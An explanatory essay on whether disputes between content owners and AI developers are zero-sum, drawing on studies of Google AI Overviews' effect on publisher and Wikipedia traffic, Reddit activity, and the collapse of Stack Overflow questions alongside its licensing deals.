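# Data owners, AI developers and revenue sharing: is the dispute over content a zero-sum game?

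## What each side wants and when a game is zero-sum

Products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results answer questions in prose. Much of the material for those answers comes from other people's work, such as news reports, encyclopedia articles, forum posts, books, photographs and computer code. A data owner is anyone who holds the rights to such work or controls access to it. An AI developer is a company that trains a model or runs a product that uses one to answer questions. Data owners have sued developers, blocked their crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) and in some cases sold them licences. Some of those licences include a revenue share, which is a payment set as a percentage of what an AI product earns.

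The two sides' interests only partly conflict. A newspaper wants income from advertisers and subscribers, Wikipedia wants donors and volunteer editors, and nearly every site owner wants visitors, since visitors bring the rest. A developer wants a wide supply of accurate and current material at a low price. The two sides conflict over the price but not necessarily over the supply, because a developer's AI has less material for its answers when sources close down.

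### The exchange of content for traffic

For most of the web's history, search engines and websites did not pay each other. A search engine copied a site's pages, ranked them and sent users to the site, which earned money from their visits through advertisements or subscriptions. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, calls this exchange of access for traffic an "implicit contract".

But publishers depended on Google more than Google depended on them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined referral data from a group of news publishers for its consultation *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (January 2026) and found that Google supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. It concluded that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their pages.

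Publishers complained about such intermediaries long before AI answers, usually about Google News, which lists headlines and extracts from thousands of outlets. A reader might read only the extracts, or find a story and click through to it. Three disputes, in the United States, Spain and Germany, let economists see which happened more.

In December 2009, during contract talks, Google stopped posting stories from the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, for about seven weeks, while Yahoo News kept them. Chiou and Tucker (2015), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared where users of the two services went next. The odds that a Google News user went on to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28% relative to Yahoo's users. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but visits to news sites rose again once the AP stories were fully back. Visits to Google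 News held steady, which suggests that readers had not been coming just to skim.

A larger shock came in Spain, where a law that took effect in January 2015 obliged aggregators to pay for links and extracts, a fee that publishers could not waive. Google closed its Spanish news service in December 2014, saying that a service without advertising could not bear the cost. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) compared Google News users in Spain with similar readers who had never used it. The closure cut the users' page views on publishers' sites by 10%. Small publishers bore most of the loss, and large ones saw no significant change in total traffic. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) used French newspapers as the comparison. Its published version puts the fall in daily visits at between 8% and 14%, with some evidence that advertising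 revenue fell too.

In Germany, where a new law let publishers charge for extracts, Google asked them to forgo payment or accept shorter extracts. More than 200 publishers refused to forgo payment in October 2014, but Calzada and Gil report that they soon gave in. As a group, these publishers lost no significant traffic, but Axel Springer's outlets lost 8% of their visits. Axel Springer is a large publisher that had campaigned for the law. Google News was bringing publishers more readers than it took from them.

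### How an answer differs from a link

That record is a poor guide to AI answers, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. An aggregator mostly sends readers to other pages, whereas an AI Overview appears before the ordinary links and can give readers what they would otherwise have clicked to find. The amount of text displayed may matter less than it seems. Google News carried AP stories at some length, and readers still clicked onwards, presumably because they are more likely to want further reading on a news story than on a settled factual question.

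The difference shows up in how people use the two kinds of product. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is imperfect, since a session is not a query and people also use ChatGPT for drafting and calculation, which don't require a visit. In a better-controlled test, a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% when they appeared. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the publishers' grievance is economic: they tolerated indexing because it brought visits, and providers of language models offered no such return.

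AI developers use content in two ways, and the difference affects what a payment can achieve. Training use is copying content to build a model. Grounding is fetching content when a user asks a question and basing the answer on it. The CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), describes grounding as "formulating and fact checking" responses. A model can explain long division from its training alone, but to report yesterday's council vote it needs a page that somebody has written about the vote.

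Refusing training works differently from refusing grounding. The Google setting that withholds pages from training applies to future Gemini models, not to those already trained. Grounding happens anew with each question, so it is easier to count, charge for and stop. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, objects to pricing the two separately, because retrieval would be useless without a model that had already learned from publishers' work. That is a fair point about who contributed what, but the two payments still differ in timing. A payment for grounding can fund next year's reporting, while a payment for past training concerns work that already exists.

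### Fixed totals and totals that can grow

In a zero-sum game, the total is fixed, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Two heirs dividing a bank account are in this position. An author and a developer settling a claim over a novel that went into a training set years ago are almost in it too, because the novel exists whatever they agree, and each extra dollar for the author is a dollar less for the developer.

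The sum of the two sides' payoffs changes when the payment affects how much content people make. A positive-sum arrangement raises that sum enough for both sides to gain. Whether they will accept it depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets without an agreement.

Suppose a publisher spends 70 a year on its work and earns 100. AI answers then satisfy many of its readers, and its revenue drops to 60. The developer earns 55 from its answers if the publisher keeps working and 5 if the publisher stops.

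| Situation | Publisher's profit | Developer's earnings | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI answers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| AI answers, no payment, publisher continues | −10 | 55 | 45 |
| AI answers, publisher stops | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AI answers, developer pays 40 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

Without a payment, the publisher stops publishing, because earning nothing is better than losing 10. The developer's gain then falls from 55 to 5. Any payment from 10 to 50 is acceptable to both, because the publisher at least breaks even and the developer keeps at least 5. A payment of 40 restores the publisher's old profit and leaves the developer with 15, three times what it would have if the publisher stopped.

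Within that range the game is zero-sum again, because raising the price from 20 to 30 creates no value and only moves 10 from the developer to the owner. Both sides want a deal but disagree over its terms, so they can be sincere both when they talk of partnership and when they sue.

A deal may be better for both sides than no deal and still leave the publisher poorer than it was before AI answers arrived. Suppose the answers earned the developer 30 instead of 55. The developer would then pay at most 25, and the publisher's profit would be at most 15, half of what it made before.

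The example also leaves out time. A publisher does not close on the day its revenue falls, so for a while the developer can have the 55 without paying. Peyronnet models this for the web as a whole. A publisher of quality θ, from 0 to 1, earns r(1 − e)θ if it stays open to an AI search engine's crawler, where r is the revenue search traffic would bring per unit of quality and e is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. A publisher that blocks the crawler earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is a fixed cost of leaving.

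With illustrative values of r = 100, ω = 60 and κ = 10, no publisher leaves until the engine keeps more than half of the value. When it keeps 80%, staying open pays 20θ and leaving pays 60θ − 10, so every publisher with quality θ above 0.25 leaves. The best publishers leave first because their earnings elsewhere rise with quality, while the cost of leaving is fixed.

Publishers who stay have less money for new work. Above a certain value of e, new content no longer replaces what goes stale, and the open web's stock of usable material shrinks towards zero. An engine that optimises only its current answers can cross that threshold, while one that maximises its long-run average stays below it. Under a further technical condition, Peyronnet proves that the rate of extraction approaches the threshold as the number of engines grows, because an engine that holds back bears the whole loss but shares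 the benefit with its rivals. These results depend on assumed relationships, especially that new content grows in proportion to publishers' revenue.

The publisher is in a weaker position if rivals supply the same facts, because the developer would still earn 54 without it. The developer will then pay at most 1, but the publisher needs 10 to stay, so they make no deal. If only this publisher leaves, the pair's combined total rises from 45 to 54. But every rival may get the same offer, and if they all stop, the developer loses the 54 too. When content overlaps, a developer can therefore gain almost nothing from any single publisher while still depending on the group.

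### Three tests for a payment scheme

The same three tests apply to any scheme for paying data owners. The first is whether cooperation leaves the two sides better off in total than no agreement would. The sign of a gain is content that would disappear, or move out of the developer's reach, without the payment. A settlement over old books passes only to the extent that it leads authors to expect similar money for future books. A payment that keeps a local reporter at work passes easily, provided nobody else would have covered the same meetings.

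The second test is whether each side does better with a deal than with its outside option. Spain's compulsory fee failed this test because Google was better off closing the service than paying, and publishers lost readers. Outside options also depend on the law and on how publishers' controls are designed. For a long time, publishers could stay out of AI Overviews only by also giving up the descriptive text in their ordinary search listings. Google's own research, published in 2019, had found that less detailed listings cut traffic by 45%. The CMA's final decision, also titled *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 2026), orders Google to let publishers withhold content from its AI without any penalty in ordinary search, partly to strengthen publishers' negotiating position. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months for controls over single pages.

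Suppose such a control let the publisher in the example leave the AI answers and bring its revenue back up to 85. Without a deal, its profit would be 15 instead of 0, so the lowest payment it would accept would rise from 10 to 25. The total from cooperating would still be 45, so the rule would change the bargain without adding to the amount the two could divide.

The third test is whether making better content earns more. Suppose the publisher could spend another 10 on reporting, and that this would add 20 to the developer's earnings. Together they would be 10 better off. Under a flat fee of 40, the publisher would pay the whole cost and get none of the gain, so it would not spend the money unless it expected a higher fee at the next renewal. If it received 60% of the extra earnings, it would get 12 for spending 10, so it would do the extra reporting. A powerful buyer may not offer such terms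 unprompted. *Market Design for AI* (2026) finds that an AI firm with enough buying power can profit by setting the price of content too low to get the best effort from the people who make it.

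## Google's AI Overviews and the traffic publishers lose

The publisher in the worked example lost 40% of its revenue when AI answers arrived, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Actual losses are harder to measure. The best evidence so far concerns AI Overviews, which Google added to ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024 and had extended to more than 100 countries by early 2025.

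Simply comparing searches with and without an Overview would mislead, because Google chooses which searches get one and may mostly choose questions that a few sentences can settle, where people would click less anyway. Comparing traffic before and after the launch is also flawed, because other things changed in the same months. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the search-data company Ahrefs put the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and at 58% in February 2026. Overviews may explain all or only some of that increase.

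### An experiment that hid Overviews

Agarwal and Sen avoided both problems by deciding at random who would see Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All of them used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer, and each installed an extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

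The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It redirected all searches by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. More than 95% of the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

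Google showed an Overview, or would have shown one, on about 42% of searches. The April 2026 draft gives these averages per search:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Organic clicks, searches with an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches, searches with an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Sponsored clicks, searches with an Overview | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Organic clicks, searches without an Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
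| Organic clicks, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Organic clicks are clicks on links to outside websites, excluding advertisements, and a zero-click search is one after which the user visits no outside website. The fourth row is a check on the method because it covers searches where Google had no Overview for the extension to hide. In those searches, the two groups' click rates differed by no more than chance would explain.

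In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen estimate that Overviews reduce organic clicks by 39.8% and increase zero-click searches by 34.5%. According to PPC Land's account of the revision, hiding Overviews raised clicks from 0.37 to 0.62 per search, an increase of about two-thirds. This percentage is larger than the 39.8% fall because it is measured from the lower number of clicks with Overviews, while the fall is measured from the higher number without them.

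The last row of the table may matter more to publishers as a group. Across all searches, including the majority with no Overview, clicks were about 19% lower when Overviews were on. That loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often.

The loss was uneven. More than 80% of Overviews appeared at the very top of the page, where they cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect. Moving every Overview down the page might not restore the clicks, though, because Google chooses the position and may use the lower slots for a different kind of question. Below a top-placed Overview, the publisher with the first ordinary result lost the most, about half its clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12.

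The type of search seems to matter too. PPC Land reports a clear effect on informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, but they had fewer of these searches and could have missed a modest effect.

The experiment excluded phones and every browser except Chrome. Participants agreed to install tracking software and had to show a record of regular browsing, so they may not be typical. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people Agarwal and Sen had planned for in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to see habits change, but the effect doesn't look like a brief reaction to a new page layout. Sen said on Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the two main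 groups after the two weeks and got consistent results.

The AI Mode results are weaker evidence because many participants in that group removed the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed were no longer a random selection. The AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, against 0.52 in the control group, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised the number. The gap suggests that conversational search sends fewer visitors to websites, but it doesn't establish how many fewer.

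### Why Wikipedia's loss looks smaller

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan looked at the publisher's side by comparing search traffic to the same Wikipedia articles in different languages. The foundation that runs Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of how many readers reach each article from a search engine. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, where Overviews became standard in May 2024. Readers of the German and French editions live mostly in countries that did not get Overviews by default until 2025, so few of those readers saw them before then.

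All three editions lost search visitors during 2024. In the German comparison, which covers 499,927 articles, average monthly search visits to an English article fell from 4,222 before May to 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2%. Dividing 84.3% by 89.2% gives 94.5%, so English traffic was 5.45% lower than the German trend would predict. In the French comparison, the gap was 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. These figures come from the October 2026 version of their paper; other papers still cite an earlier estimate of about 15%.

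The method assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving in step if Overviews had never appeared. If English readers took up ChatGPT faster than German readers in those months, for instance, some of the 5.45% would be due to ChatGPT. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant break when they tested a false launch date of March 2024. They also calculated how far the assumption could fail before the result became indistinguishable from zero, and the margin is moderate. With German as the comparison, the result survives unrelated divergences up to 40% as large as the biggest one seen before the launch. With French, the limit is 35%.

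The declines of 5% and 39.8% measure different things. The experiment measured clicks on searches where an Overview was due to appear. The Wikipedia study averaged over everyone who reached the English edition from any search engine, and most of them had seen no Overview. A rough calculation assumes that 40% of readers are American, that 90% of those use Google, and that Overviews appear on between 18% of searches (the figure from outside audits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite) and 42% (the experiment's figure). If each Overview cuts clicks by 39.8%, search traffic to English Wikipedia should fall by between 2.6% and 6.0%, a range that includes the measured declines.

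The calculation is too crude to prove that the two studies agree. It leaves out readers in Britain and India, who got Overviews in August 2024, and assumes that Wikipedia is a typical website. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that other publishers may lose more than Wikipedia, and that the experiment's volunteers may have been unusually active and knowledgeable.

Wikipedia sells no advertising, but the lost visits mean fewer potential donors and editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that 100 million visits would be worth $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month to a site that carries advertising, counting only the first page each visitor would have opened.

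### The Reddit exception

Reddit, the discussion site, appears to have gained from AI Overviews. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search but keeps them out of Overviews, so Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used them as a comparison group in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They tracked 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared activity before and after Google extended Overviews to six more countries on 15 August 2024. Daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

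Their explanation is that a summary can replace a factual answer more easily than a conversation. Someone who wants the capital of France has no reason to read further, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may click through to a Reddit thread cited in the Overview. Consistent with this, the effect in communities built on opinions and personal experience was 2.3 times as large for comments and 2.8 times as large for commenters as in communities built on facts.

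After Google launched AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page, experience-based communities lost their extra gain in comments, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%.

Comments are also an imperfect guide to traffic. A community could gain commenters while losing the larger number of visitors who read one answer and leave, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure visits or advertising income. Americans had already had Overviews for three months by August 2024, so the "before" period included some exposure to them.

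Even if the gain is real, few publishers could repeat it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit seldom ranked at the top of ordinary results but became one of the sources that Overviews cite most after a data-sharing agreement with Google. Reddit therefore gained visibility from citations while having few top positions to lose. Most publishers can expect little traffic from citations, which produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

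### Small publishers and the wider fall in search traffic

Chartbeat, a company that measures audiences for news and media sites, has much broader data but no comparison group. In Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), the fall in search traffic depends heavily on a site's size:

| Daily page views | Change in search traffic |
|---|---:|
| More than 100,000 | −22% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
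| 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |

Chartbeat labels these year-over-year changes, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which published the figures first, gives the period as two years. The ranking by size is the same either way.

Chartbeat says this is because well-known publishers have readers who come to them directly. The pattern was similar when people took up chatbots. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8%, while traffic to the 500 largest did not decline significantly. This is a problem for any payment scheme that relies on negotiation, because the publishers with the largest losses tend to have the least to bargain with.

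Total readership has fallen far less than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat considers within the normal range after a year full of elections. Readers increasingly arrived from other pages on the same site, or through emails and messaging apps. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of page views, far too little to replace the lost search traffic.

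Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visitors in July 2026 than in July 2025, twice the previous year's rate of decline, according to Chartbeat data in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In North America, search supplied 12% of publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. A share can fall because other sources grow, as Southern (2026) cautions in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, but Chartbeat also says that total traffic across its network stayed steady. If it stayed steady in North America too, page views from search there fell by about 43%, close to the 40% figure.

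The experiment's numbers imply that Overviews cause a loss of about 19% over all searches, which is too small to explain all of this decline. The timing is also odd. In August 2025, more than a year after the American launch, search still supplied a stable share of traffic to 565 American and British news sites, according to Chartbeat data reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025). Those data included Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, which may have hidden some of the decline. Since then, Google has shown Overviews on more searches, and more people have turned to chatbots and probably to AI Mode, which Google had already launched by that summer. Chartbeat's figures can't be used to separate the effects of these changes from one another, or from changes in how Google ranks news.

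Publishers have to plan for the decline whatever its cause. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports a survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who expected to lose 43% of their search visitors within three years. Editors who believe that forecast may cut their reporting budgets well before the loss occurs.

### Google's defence

Google disputes that its AI features have greatly reduced traffic to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, the company describes the total number of organic clicks it sends to websites as "relatively stable year-over-year" and says people are searching more than before. PPC Land reports that Liz Reid, a Google vice-president responsible for search, has also argued that visitors who arrive after seeing an Overview stay longer on the site and are more inclined to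 buy.

Even if the first claim is true, publishers could still be losing visits because of Overviews. If people search more every year for other reasons, clicks can hold steady when they would have grown without Overviews. Overviews would make up for the clicks they take away only if they caused the extra searching, and the experiment found no sign of that. But its estimate is imprecise. Over the two weeks, people whose Overviews were hidden made about 5 fewer searches than the control group, which made 98, with a margin of error of about 17 either way.

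Total clicks per person are a better measure because they include any extra searching. On searches that would normally trigger an Overview, people in the control group made about 16 organic clicks each over two weeks. Those with Overviews hidden made between 7 and 8 more, a difference well outside the margin of error.

The experiment also bears on Reid's claim. If Overviews mainly removed careless clicks, the remaining clicks should have led to more engaged visits than clicks made without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. They found no meaningful difference in any of these.

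They could not see purchases, and Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else or might have enough data to detect improvements for particular kinds of site. But to make up for losing 39.8% of its clicks, a publisher would need each remaining click to be worth about 66% more.

### Who gains from the lost visits

Whether the total has grown or shrunk depends on how much Google and its users gain from the visits that publishers lose.

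Users reported no benefit from Overviews. In the survey at the end of the experiment, people with and without them gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, at around 4 out of 5. The survey could detect a strong reaction, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But it came after two weeks, and Agarwal conceded to Seufert that people might not remember small gains in convenience by then. Saving even a few seconds per search could add up to a good deal of time over billions of searches.

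Nobody outside Google has measured what Google gains. The experiment showed no change in sponsored clicks, but there were only about two per hundred searches, so a commercially important change could have gone unnoticed. PPC Land cites a study by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, in which the rate of paid clicks on searches with Overviews fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. That study was a before-and-after comparison of 42 client organisations, so it can't show that Overviews caused the fall. Google has also begun selling advertising inside Overviews.

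Google may also gain by keeping users who would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT. The experiment could not detect this because its participants already used Google as their main search engine and were followed only briefly. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT sessions led to outside websites far less often than Google searches did, so publishers might have lost some of the same visits to ChatGPT even if Google had never introduced Overviews.

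In the worked example, the developer's earnings limited what it would pay, but there is no public figure for what Google earns from Overviews. If Google's gain is large, it could compensate publishers for their lost visits and still profit. If the gain is small, there would be little revenue to share, and changing the page would do more good than a payment. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that Google could show an Overview only to people who ask for it, but he doubted that Google would do so without regulation.

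## Stack Overflow and the supply of new content

A lost visit immediately costs a publisher money, but it harms an AI developer only if people write less as a result and the developer needed what they would have written. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, is the best-documented test case, because the number of new questions has fallen almost to zero since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

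### How lost visits could become lost content

Before chatbots, a programmer who got an error message she couldn't explain would have searched the web and probably landed on a Stack Overflow page about the same error. If she found none, she might have posted a question, and a volunteer might have answered it. The exchange stayed on a public page, where other programmers could find it and AI developers could copy it for training.

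When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of using Stack Overflow, the site loses a visitor and perhaps a question. Volunteers have less to answer and a smaller audience, which matters because reputation is their main reward. Some leave. The remaining questions get slower or worse replies, so more programmers turn to chatbots. After a few years, models have little public material about recent software to learn from, and they answer questions about it less well.

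A newspaper that loses readers loses the money that pays its reporters. Stack Overflow's readers also write its content, so if they leave, new content can disappear even while the company has plenty of money.

The loop can also slow itself, because if chatbots do badly on new software, programmers have a reason to bring those questions back to the forum, provided that enough experts are still there to answer them.

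### The first six months after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the chatbot's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow's weekly posts, including questions and answers, with those of four similar sites. Two were programming forums for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics forums, and early ChatGPT handled mathematics poorly.

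Posting fell relative to the comparison sites, by 15% on average over the first six months and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on those sites too. The estimated fall for questions alone is 10%, and is significant only at the 10% level.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, measured visits as well as questions. They used a weighted mix of other popular websites that had closely tracked Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT to estimate what that traffic would have been without it. Actual traffic was about 1 million people a day, or 12%, below the estimate. Questions on the 50 most popular topics also fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks, compared with the same months a year earlier.

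Reddit communities devoted to the same programming topics showed no detectable decline. Burtch and colleagues think this is because people go to Reddit partly to socialize, whereas they go to Stack Overflow for an answer.

The two studies disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by only about 8% among first-time posters, but by about 21% among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before. They also found no change in the votes that posts received, so ChatGPT was not replacing only bad questions.

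Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped Stack Overflow users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. Those who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers afterwards. Those who had mainly asked questions posted more answers, but these grew more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Some of the remaining content attributed to humans was therefore probably AI-assisted.

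### From 109,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

The early estimates now look small. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---:|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

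Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). By 24 October, that month's count stood at 808. Monthly figures vary with the date of the query (for July 2026, PPC Land reports 1,442 and Cornelißen 1,175). The database also omits deleted questions, and since older questions have had more time to be deleted, the true fall is probably steeper.

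AI did not cause all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. Monthly questions had already dropped by 47% between the peak in March 2014 and ChatGPT's launch, and many users blamed moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike and changes to the site's AI policy in 2023 make the later figures harder to interpret. The comparison sites can't help isolate AI's effect after mid-2023, because by then capable models were available in Russia and China and could handle mathematics.

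Still, the number of questions took more than eight years to halve in the earlier decline, then fell by 99% in less than four. In Stack Overflow surveys reviewed in *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. It is hard to see what besides AI tools could have caused such a large drop.

It is less clear whether the brake worked, though at first there were signs that it did. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li in which questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

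The mix of questions kept changing. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to grade questions about the programming language Python. The share rated advanced rose from 15% to about 54% in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, and topics with little existing material gained relative to well-covered ones. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge "persists".

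But these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the rest of the site followed the same pattern, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Either the experts had left, or chatbots had become good enough that programmers no longer needed the experts' help. The second explanation would be far better for AI developers, but we can't tell from the question counts which is right.

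### Weaker signs at Wikipedia

Wikipedia also depends on volunteers, but the evidence that they are writing less is thin. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, write its own version of each of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. They then compared articles that resembled the model's version with articles that didn't, reasoning that ChatGPT could more easily replace the first group.

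In articles' first six months, monthly views of the similar group fell by about 29,000 relative to the dissimilar group after ChatGPT's launch. Monthly edits fell by about seven on the same comparison, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on edits to older articles was close to zero. After statistical adjustments, views of the similar articles barely changed, while views of the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have slowed growth in views of the similar articles, but only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

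*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the languages it examined. Both studies use data from before AI Overviews, and editors may react more slowly than readers. Programmers post questions because they are stuck, and a chatbot can often help them in seconds. Many Wikipedia editors write because they enjoy the subject, which a chatbot doesn't take away, so Wikipedia may lose fewer contributors than Stack Overflow.

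### Licences for the company, credit for the volunteers

Stack Overflow has earned money from AI developers even as its users left. In May 2024, Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its posts through a data connection called OverflowAPI. OpenAI promised in *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) that the material would appear in ChatGPT with credit to its source. Other AI companies pay a flat fee to train on the public posts, according to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, would not give figures but compared the agreements to Reddit's, which have brought in more than $200 million.

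These licences are unusual because the posts were already free to copy under Creative Commons terms, which require credit and require adaptations to be shared on the same terms. That weakens Stack Overflow's bargaining position. Buyers are paying partly for convenience. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, on similar agreements for Wikipedia, notes that collecting data through such a connection is much faster than crawling web pages.

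The volunteers who had written the posts got credit at best; neither Stack Overflow nor OpenAI announced any payment to them. Some objected that nobody had asked for their consent. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reported that Stack Overflow suspended some accounts when users tried to delete or alter their answers in protest.

Stack Overflow's revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT appeared, to $115 million a year, and its annual loss has narrowed from $84 million to $22 million, according to Sherwood News. Licensing doesn't account for all of the improvement. Most of the income comes from business products, chiefly a private version of the forum with AI features, and layoffs reduced costs. But the owner, Prosus, has written off about two-thirds of the purchase price, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*.

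Even so, revenue rose while the supply of new questions nearly stopped. Peyronnet's model of the web, in which new content grows in proportion to publishers' revenue, doesn't fit a site like this. The volunteers own the copyright in their posts and the company controls access to them, so "data owner" here covers two groups with different interests. A licence can leave both the company and the AI developer better off than no deal and still fail the third test, because volunteers earn nothing extra for writing better answers.

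Paying the volunteers might not fix this either, because the site is short of questions. A programmer who has already got an answer from a chatbot has little reason to post the question there.

The licences also pay mostly for content that already exists. Stack Overflow's archive holds about 24 million questions, and at September's rate the site would need some 2,000 years to collect as many again. A fee for that archive is therefore nearly zero-sum, like the settlement over an old novel.

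### What developers can use instead

Models became much better at programming in the same years that Stack Overflow's users largely stopped posting. This counts against the prediction that losing new content would quickly hurt AI developers. They could still train on the site's archive, and they had other material.

Programming is unusually easy for a model to practise. A developer can give it a task and a set of tests, have it write many programs, run them all and train it on the ones that pass. A similar method works in mathematics when software can check a proof or a final answer. People don't have to write the solutions, but the method works only if a machine can recognise a correct one.

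Users' conversations with chatbots are another source. When someone pastes in an error, tries the suggested fix and replies that it failed, the developer can see much of what a forum thread would have contained. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this record belongs to the chatbot's owner. Rivals can't train on it, so a large developer could gain an advantage as users take their questions to its chatbot instead of the public forum. That developer then has less reason to pay to keep the forum running, even if the industry as a whole would benefit.

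Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is material written by a model. The best-known objection is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense.

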